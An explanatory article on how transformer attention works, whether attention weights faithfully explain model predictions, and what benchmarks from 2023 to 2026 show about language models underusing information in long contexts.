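# Why language models underuse information in their context, and what attention can explain about it

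## How does attention work, and what would it explain?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Its context is everything it receives for one answer: instructions, documents, examples and the conversation so far. Its stored knowledge is what it learned in training, which is held in the network's fixed numbers. A model underuses its context when it gives a wrong or worse answer even though the context contains the information needed for the right one. For example, a user might paste in a contract with a sixty-day notice period and ask how long the notice period is, and the model might answer "thirty days".

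Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, carries information from one place in the text to another and produces a number for each pair of places. Anyone with access to the model's internals can print these numbers and use them to colour in the text. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and saw heads whose behaviour seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. So when a model misses the sixty days, it is natural to check the numbers to see whether the model "looked" at the clause. How much this check can establish depends on how the numbers are produced.

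A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which is typically one token when it has a space in front, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Each token becomes a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer and up to tens of thousands in large models. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own. At the last position, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

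A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The attention part moves information between positions, and as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out, it is the only part of the transformer that does. If a clause on page 12 is to affect an answer at the end of the text, attention heads have to carry its information there, either directly or through intermediate positions. This follows from the architecture alone, and it makes attention the obvious first place to look when the clause has no effect.

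### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, eight in the original transformer. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and so gets three shorter vectors per position. The query stands for what the position needs, the key for what the position offers for matching, and the value for what the position passes on if there is a match. To compute its output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results). It divides each of these scores by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vectors, and puts them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head then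 adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a last matrix, $W_O$, translates the sum back into the format of the residual stream:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{\ell\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_\ell/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the query and key vectors. If the entries of these vectors behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where training hardly makes progress.

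This example uses invented numbers and the three tokens "keep", "that" and "in", after which "mind" would be a good next token. The query at "in" is (2, 1, 0, 1), so $d_k$ is 4 and its square root is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| that | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (2, 0) |
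| in | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (2, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 0) = (0.42, 0.67). If $W_O$ writes the second of these numbers into the residual stream along a direction that raises the logit of "mind", attending to "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". Position "in" also attends to itself, which is normal. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head always has to attend to something, and heads with nothing relevant to retrieve often put most of their weight on a fairly meaningless position, called an attention sink, such as the first token.

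The condition $j\le i$ in the formula is the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting each next token, so a position must not have access to the tokens after it. The model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. In the example, "that" can attend only to "keep" and itself, and "keep" can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. Because of the mask, if a question comes after a contract, the model computes the keys and values for every clause without any influence from the question.

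Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on word order, so models need an extra signal for position. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* names rotary position encoding (RoPE) as the most common choice for standard attention and its grouped-query variant.

RoPE also adds almost no computation, according to that 2026 overview. Su, Lu and colleagues proposed the method in *RoFormer* (2021). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, so the score now depends on how far apart the two tokens are. It becomes $q_i^\top R^{\,j-i}k_j$, where $R$ is the rotation for one step. The pairs turn at different speeds, from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian. For two arrows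 that start out aligned, the fastest pair's contribution is proportional to 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token, −0.99 at three and 0.96 at six. The slowest pair's contribution hardly changes over a thousand tokens.

Under RoPE, whether attention scores decay with distance depends on the query and key, so the decay that Su and colleagues argued for cannot be assumed to explain why models miss facts far back in the text. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found decay when all entries of the query and key were equal, but not when they drew the entries at random, which makes the expected score zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance. Gemma 7B, the open model they examined, has heads that use the fast rotations to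 pick out the previous token, though the model relies mostly on the slow ones.

The description so far applies to softmax attention, which many recent models use in only some of their layers. Designers have turned to linear attention and related recurrent layers to save memory. These layers compress the past into a state of fixed size, so individual past tokens are "no longer directly retrievable" (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). Of the 101 models listed in LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 22 have such layers and only one has no self-attention at all. In a model that mixes the two kinds of layer, softmax weights show at most part of how information moves between tokens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that removing the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less in every model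 studied, even with all the softmax layers still in place.

### Where a head attends, and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the arithmetic of a head in a form that much later work relies on. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, and we leave out the scaling and the position encoding, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j$, and position $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$ to position $i$. The four matrices appear only as two products. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and how the copy affects the output.

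The separation is exact, as Elhage and colleagues illustrate with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording all the attention weights, and then running it again with those weights frozen. The QK circuits are not used in the second run. In the paper's small models, which have at most two layers and no MLPs, the logits then become a linear function of the tokens. If the value of "keep" in the table above were changed from (0, 1) to (0, 0.1), the head would still give "keep" a weight of 0.67, and an attention picture would look the same, but the push towards "mind" would shrink to a tenth of its size.

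The split between the QK and OV circuits can itself cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found that in one-layer models, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", so it promotes "mind" and "bay" in both cases. The head attends to the right word but also promotes a wrong continuation, and the attention weights don't show why. These are toy models, and the researchers did not measure how much such errors hurt performance or whether they persist in large models.

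### Three claims that one picture invites

An attention picture usually shows a text with some tokens shaded, darker for a higher attention weight. It proves that the model "looked" at a token if "looked" means that one head in one layer gave that weight to the token's position. But that head is one of hundreds or thousands. Also, above the first layer, the residual stream at a position may hold information about other tokens too.

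Saying that the shaded text influenced the answer means that without this text, or with the path from it blocked, the model would have given a different answer or at least a different probability. Attention weights alone cannot establish this, since the effect also depends on the OV circuit, the other heads and all later layers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how early work assumed, rarely saying so, that tokens a model attends to strongly should matter for its decision. Testing that assumption requires an intervention, such as ablation (switching a component off) or activation patching (copying in an internal value from another run).

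Even a proven influence on an answer may not explain why the model gave it, which is what someone debugging a wrong answer wants to know. Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off at a second "Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes the attention weights and traces what flows through them, so it captures the information that moved between positions "but not why the model moved that information". For this text, it finds a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer. Kamath and colleagues comment that this amounts to saying that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which explains very little, since it leaves open why the model attended to that token and not another.

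Their own answer comes from the QK side. They broke the query and key vectors into features, which are directions in the residual stream that people can label, and looked for the pairs of features that produced the high scores. One group of heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" onto the token "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads then matched on names in general and on names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys in selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This comes much closer to explaining why the model repeated "Sally", and it required both decomposing the scores and intervening on them.

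### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers have a pair of words for the difference between an explanation that is right about the model and one that merely satisfies its reader. In Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*,

 the faithful explanation is the one that accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and the plausible one is the one that convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) spells out that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct, and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

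Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system "explains" each answer by shading random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because nonsensical shading warns them of a bad answer, even though the shading has nothing to do with how the model reached it. The example also counts against asking people whether an attention map looks sensible. They would already have to know how the model works to judge whether the map is faithful, so their approval measures plausibility. On this view, a heat map is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and that claim needs testing. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than require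 it to be perfectly faithful.

A low attention weight on the sixty-day clause is not enough to show that the model answered "thirty" because it "did not look at the fact". That explanation seems plausible because people get questions wrong when they skip a page, but it combines three claims of different strength. The first is that the weight was low, which we can read directly, at least for the heads in the picture. The second is that the clause had no influence on the answer. This does not follow from the low weight, because information can travel in stages. In the Aunt Sally case, the first "Aunt" helps to produce the answer through the token "Sally", and the final position need not attend to the first "Aunt" at all. The third claim, which goes further still, is that the low weight caused the error. It implies that the model would have answered "sixty" with more attention to the clause.

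Even if all of this holds, we still have to explain why the weight was low. That is hard because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so each position's weight depends on the scores of all the others. The clause may have matched the query poorly, or it may have matched well but other text matched better. Tan and colleagues mention this competition between positions as one reason why a longer context window does not guarantee that a model uses distant evidence reliably. Kamath and colleagues can list what raised or lowered the score at any given position, but they do not yet have an automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter, and so to explain why a head attended to one position rather than another.

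## How much of their context do language models leave unused?

If a model answers "thirty days" when the contract in its context specifies sixty, it may have had trouble finding the clause, or it might have given the same answer with only the clause in its context. To tell which, researchers ask the same question several times and change only the context.

Researchers can remove the contract, in what they call a closed-book test, so that any correct answers come from the model's stored knowledge. They can also provide only the relevant clause, to measure accuracy when there is nothing to search through. Accuracy with the full contract usually lies between these two results. They can move the clause without rewording it, so that any change in accuracy must come from the order of the text. Or they can edit the clause to contradict what the model probably learned in training. If the clause now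 gives 83 days and the model answers "83", it almost certainly took the number from the contract, whereas it could reasonably have guessed "thirty" without using the contract.

These comparisons help to separate failures that look the same to the user. If the model answers "sixty" once the clause is moved to the top of the contract, it had missed the clause because of its position. If it answers "thirty" wherever the clause appears, but gets details right that it could not have guessed, such as the other party's address, then stored knowledge probably overrode the text, since thirty days is a common notice period. A model can also find a fact without using it, for example by quoting the clause correctly on request but still counting thirty days when the user asks for the last day of the contract. These causes can combine. A clause in an awkward position may still make "sixty" more likely,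 but not enough to outweigh a strong bias towards "thirty".

### The middle of the context in 2023

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. For each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. The researchers varied the answer passage's position in the list and counted an output as correct if it contained any accepted answer. Twenty passages came to only about 3,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

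The preprint *Lost in the Middle* (2023) lists accuracy at each position. The table gives some of its results for twenty passages, in percent, next to the two comparison scores.

| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st passage | Answer in 10th | Answer in 20th | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
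| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

With the answer in the tenth passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points lower than with the answer in the first, and slightly lower than with no passages at all. The prompt told the models to use the passages, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been misled by a passage without the correct answer, or failed to give an answer it could have produced without any passages. The best-known result from Liu and colleagues is that accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, high when the answer is near the start or end of the context and low when it is in the middle.

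For two of the four models, though, the drop in accuracy came more from the presence of nineteen other passages than from the position of the right one. The accuracy of Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across the five positions in the twenty-passage test. Even at its best position, Claude-1.3 scored 16 points lower than with the right passage alone, and MPT-30B-Instruct scored almost 26 points lower.

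Raw accuracy also overstates how much the models used the passages, because they could answer many of the questions without them. A rough correction is to measure how much of the gain from the right passage remains in the longer context. The right passage alone raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 56.1% to 88.3%, a gain of 32.2 points. With nineteen distractors added, about 61% of that gain remained when the right passage came first, 22% when it came last, and none when it came tenth. For Claude-1.3, the figures are 42%, 42% and 31%.

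To check whether the models struggled only because the distractors were too similar to the answer passage, Liu and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages as distractors instead. All models did better, but they still had trouble using the whole context. The researchers also shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, in case the models had learned that search results come in order of relevance, but the U-shape remained. GPT-4 had higher accuracy and the same dip, though the researchers tested it on only 500 questions because of the cost.

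The researchers also tried a task with almost no language. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while other models failed often, especially in the middle of the longer lists. When the researchers put the requested identifier both before and after the list, every model became nearly perfect, and GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K), the version with the longer context window, got all 300-pair lists right. Without the extra copy, the worst score was 45.6%. The causal mask may explain the improvement, since only the copy before the list can influence how the model processes the list. But the same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions, so the mask can't fully explain the failures there.

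The U-shape also depended on the model. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter model favoured only the end of the context, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models showed the dip in the middle. *lost in the middle replicates*, a LessWrong post, reports a small replication with a compressed Llama-2 7B and ten passages. It also found the dip, but the curve looked more like a Nike swoosh than a U, which would fit a model that mostly favours the end. Flan-UL2 has a different architecture, in which each passage can also draw on the text after it. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position for inputs within its training length of 2,048 tokens.

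The effect limited how much extra text was worth adding in search-based systems. Going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 1 point for Claude-1.3, although the larger set contained the answer more often.

### Length and distractors in 2025

Two years later, the leading models had near-perfect scores on the usual test of long contexts, "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model for it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) argued that this test is too easy, because the question and the hidden sentence usually share words. Chroma builds retrieval software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly, which strengthens the case for fetching a few relevant passages instead of pasting in everything. It published its code,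 so others can rerun the tests.

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths and with the needle in eleven positions. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, some worded much like the question and others less so. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and one of its needles said the best advice was to write every week. The haystack was either essays by the investor Paul Graham or scientific papers, which the researchers had checked for other possible answers.

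In all the experiments, accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the planted sentence (the "needle") was less similar to the question. In short inputs, the better models handled even dissimilar needles, so matching them to the question was not too hard in itself. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, but this task was also simpler, with only one needle and no other text that nearly answered the question.

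Accuracy dropped when Chroma added a single near miss, such as the best writing tip from a college professor or the worst advice from the classmate. Four near misses lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer, while the GPT models tended to give a confident wrong one. Both count as errors in the score, but a user can at least notice a missing answer and look again.

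Some tests of how well models use their context also test outside knowledge. In an example from the NoLiMa benchmark, cited by Chroma, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A model that doesn't know the museum is in Helsinki will fail however well it uses the text. By Chroma's count, 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge.

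### Later sentences in short texts

Models can neglect parts of a short text as well. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article, with the request "With this information, tell me about [Topic]". They split each answer into single facts and used a classifier to decide which of these followed from the text. From this they computed two measures:

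$$\text{context score}=100\times\frac{\text{facts in the answer that follow from the text}}{\text{all facts in the answer}}$$

$$\text{recall}_q=\frac{\text{facts in the answer that follow from part } q \text{ of the text}}{\text{sentences in part } q}$$

In English, most models levelled off at a context score of 70 to 75. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, reached only about 55. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that models do not fully use their context, but the score isn't well suited to that claim because it measures how much of the answer comes from the text. An answer that copied only two sentences from the text would score 100 and leave the other 48 unused.

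The recall measure is more relevant to the question. In all six models, the first quarter of the text contributed most to the answer and the last quarter least. Any tendency of Wikipedia articles to put important facts first can explain little of this pattern, because recall shifted by only about 5% when the researchers shuffled the sentences for 450 questions. The result also differs from the U-shape, in which models use the end of the context well. One likely reason is that the models here were choosing what to include in a general account, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for one particular fact.

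Leaving out later sentences may not make an answer worse, since the request does not ask for completeness. Llama 3.2 90B spread its recall much more evenly when the prompt told it to use only the given text and to draw on all parts of it. This suggests that the model could use the later sentences but left them out by default. Asking it to reason step by step had the opposite effect and lowered recall below that of the plain request.

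Tao and colleagues also tested what happens when the text contradicts stored knowledge. They took 20 topics with 20 sentences each and swapped names of people and places to make every sentence false. Context scores fell in all six models, by between 2.5 points (Qwen 3 235B) and 11 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 76 to 65). The models mostly went along with the false text, and stored knowledge replaced a modest part of it. The score doesn't show whether a model silently fell back on what it had learned or pointed out the error, and a user would judge the two very differently. When only half the sentences were false, all six models followed the text more closely if the true half came first.

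### What is left in late 2026

Newer models largely avoid the failure described in *Lost in the Middle*, in which models use information in the middle of their context less reliably than information at the beginning or end. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple factual questions very accurately wherever the relevant document appears, even when the input almost fills the context window.

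*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, dating from July 2024 to September 2026. The models included small and large ones, with open and closed weights. For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend over release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less remains. Twenty-two findings have expired, including the difficulty of finding facts in the middle of long contexts. For comparison, a fifth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point gap would be a little over 4 points.

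The verdict describes a trend, and Queen and Zou note that a finding can stop holding in general while the effect stays strong in individual models. Anyone who analyzes an older or smaller open model to see why it misses information in the middle of its context may therefore explain that model correctly but learn little about current ones.

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they sample their questions. In *Lost in the Evidence*, Parapar (2026) repeated earlier experiments on the order and number of retrieved documents with recent models, and found that small question sets can hide or exaggerate the effect of order. When the documents came from a real search system instead of a set known to contain the answer, the effects of order and context size depended strongly on the model and on how good the search was. Conclusions from controlled experiments like the one in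 2023 did not always hold in this setting.

Test designers have meanwhile moved on to harder tasks. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a leaderboard published in September 2025, uses five tasks with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Models at the time had not yet mastered many of these tasks. In one of them, OpenAI-MRCR, a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model must give the reply to a particular one, such as the third. This requires finding the candidates and keeping track of their order. In Graphwalks, another such test, the model receives a list of connections between points and must explore the network step by step from a given start. Chroma objects that a longer input here also means a larger network, so a falling score may reflect a harder problem rather than poorer use of the text. A model could look up every connection correctly and still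 make a mistake in exploring the network.

Queen and Zou class 17 findings as weakened, meaning that the effect is smaller but still there. They include trouble with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, and with instructions spread over several turns. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce had measured the multi-turn failure in 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. *The brief decides the outcome (Microsoft Research)* (Neely, 2026) reports that performance was 39% lower on average when the simulated user supplied the details of a task bit by bit than when a single request contained them all. The models settled on a guess too soon and did not recover when the user corrected them. All the details are in the context by the last turn, so this counts as context underuse even if the conversation is short. But unlike the single request, the context also contains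 the model's premature answers, which compete with the user's corrections.

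## Do attention weights show which words an answer depended on?

Before 2019, researchers who built language-processing models often presented heat maps of attention weights as explanations of the models' predictions. Byron Wallace had done so before co-writing the best-known critique of the practice, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied to that critique.

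Both papers mainly studied BiLSTM classifiers, which are simpler than today's language models. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) reads a text word by word, once forwards and once backwards, and produces a vector for each word, called its hidden state. A single attention layer gives each word a weight and adds up the hidden states, each multiplied by its word's weight. A final layer turns this sum into a prediction, such as the probability that a film review is positive. Each text has one set of weights, and everything the model uses for its prediction passes through the weighted sum. A transformer has hundreds of sets of weights and a residual stream that lets information bypass them, so attention weights seem more likely to explain predictions in these classifiers than in a transformer.

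### Two heat maps for one review

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They used two other measures. The gradient tells how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how far the output moves. To compare these measures with the weights, they ranked the words of each text by both and computed Kendall's τ:

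$$\tau=\frac{\text{word pairs in the same order}-\text{word pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all word pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means that they agree on 55%, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The table gives the average τ for some of the datasets, with a separate average for each class in datasets that have two.

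| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM: weights and gradient | BiLSTM: weights and leave-one-out | Averaging model: weights and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of sentences about films | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | World or business news | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
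| CNN | Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model processes each word separately before the attention layer, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours. The model's attention weights agree with the gradient much better than the BiLSTM's do.

Low values of τ could partly reflect noise, because most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking by importance is nearly arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher on nearly all datasets. They leave open whether the weights agree well with the other measures for the top few words only.

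Jain and Wallace's main example is a review that includes the words "was asking myself what to do" and ends by calling the film a waste of time. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heat map shaded "waste" heavily, which seems a good explanation. Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights, keeping the model and its hidden states the same, and found a set that emphasised "was" instead but still produced an output of 0.01. When they randomly shuffled the original weights among the words, the median change in the output was 0.006. The correlation (τ) between the weights and the gradient for this review was only 0.29.

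A short calculation shows how this can happen. If the hidden states $h_t$ of all the words are close to one vector $h$, then for any weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to 1,

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t \approx h\sum_t \alpha_t = h .$$

The word "was" comes long before "waste", but a BiLSTM also reads backwards, so the hidden state at "was" may already contain the criticism from the end of the review. If so, the weights make almost no difference. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and it would also explain the averaging model's better results.

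The example is a little less dramatic than it looks. The last layer computes log-odds, which a fixed function turns into a probability, and a given shift in log-odds changes the probability less when the prediction is very confident. Going from 0.01 to 0.016 takes the same shift as going from 0.50 to about 0.62, which most people would call a noticeable change.

For the other texts, the researchers searched systematically for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical sets of weights to 0.69. In many cases, they found weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to the maximum.

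One medical task was an exception. When a model had predicted from a hospital discharge summary that the patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change its output. Jain and Wallace think that a few words identify diabetes almost with certainty, so the prediction changes sharply if the model stops attending to them. In a film review, dozens of words may support the same prediction.

### Removing what has the highest weight

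Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states mattered to the rest of the model, and set aside whether a hidden state still represents its own word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes.

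In one type of model, the final attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight was more likely to change the model's decision than removing a random one. On one of the four datasets, 8.7% of texts had a decision that changed only when the highest-weighted sentence was removed, and 1.3% had one that changed only when the random sentence was removed. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. This is probably partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

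The researchers then removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared this ranking with one based on the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Models that attended directly to single words often kept their decision until most of the text had been removed, so the few dark words on a heat map could not have been the whole reason for it.

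Serrano and Smith also varied how far information could travel before the attention layer. It could cross the whole text with a BiLSTM but reached only the nearest words with a convolutional encoder, where decisions changed after fewer removals. With no encoder, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. This fits the mixing explanation, in which attention weights are more informative about words when each vector still belongs to one word. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, a milder verdict than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

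### What the reply changed

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but criticized the ones with shuffled and adversarial weights. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and it learned to do so together with all the other layers. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from this computation and searched for new ones separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them all.

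In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false. It is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same result, because the classifier reduces each IMDB review, 179 words on average, to a single number.

This is a fair point about what the heat map measures, since most of the weighted sum in the film review did come from the position of "waste". But the second set of weights shows that the model could have reached the same verdict from the same hidden states without that emphasis. The heat map therefore shows where the sum came from, but not whether the prediction depended on the word.

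Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained BiLSTM classifiers in which every word had the same weight, to see whether the tasks needed attention at all. They then imposed the weights that the ordinary BiLSTM had learned on a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

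| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simpler model, equal weights | Simpler model, BiLSTM's weights | Simpler model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
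| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

The classifier hardly needed its attention layer on the two news datasets, so changing the weights there without affecting its predictions proves little. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets. The correlation table is also somewhat weaker evidence as a result, because its lowest values come from 20 Newsgroups, one of the two.

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simpler model on all four remaining datasets, and on three of them they helped far more than adversarial weights. So they contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. An experiment in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the weights might even encode the answer itself. The classifier computed its attention from the whole film review, but could attend only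 to the first five words and to four meaningless tokens, "A" to "D", which were the same for every review. One version of the model put 68% of its attention on "A" for positive reviews and more than 93% on the other three tokens for negative ones. The later layers could infer the verdict from these weights, although the tokens contained no information about the film. It is unknown whether something like this helped Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler model.

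They also trained the same BiLSTM from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights stayed fairly similar on SST but differed a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the distant adversarial weights on that task less impressive.

Finally, they tried to build the adversary that they had found missing: one complete model that imitates an ordinary one's predictions on all texts while using different weights. For each text, its training minimised

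$$\text{distance between the predictions}-\lambda\cdot\text{distance between the attention weights},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart. It worked. On IMDB, the adversary had an F1 of 0.906, no worse than the original, with an average divergence of 0.405 between their weights. The other three datasets gave similar results. But at the same cost in changed predictions, the weights could not move as far as in the experiments of Jain and Wallace, whose method had exaggerated the effect considerably.

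The reply therefore does not refute two of the original points. In BiLSTM classifiers, attention weights agree only weakly with other measures of importance, and two coherent models can make almost the same predictions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They defend attention maps mainly as plausible explanations.

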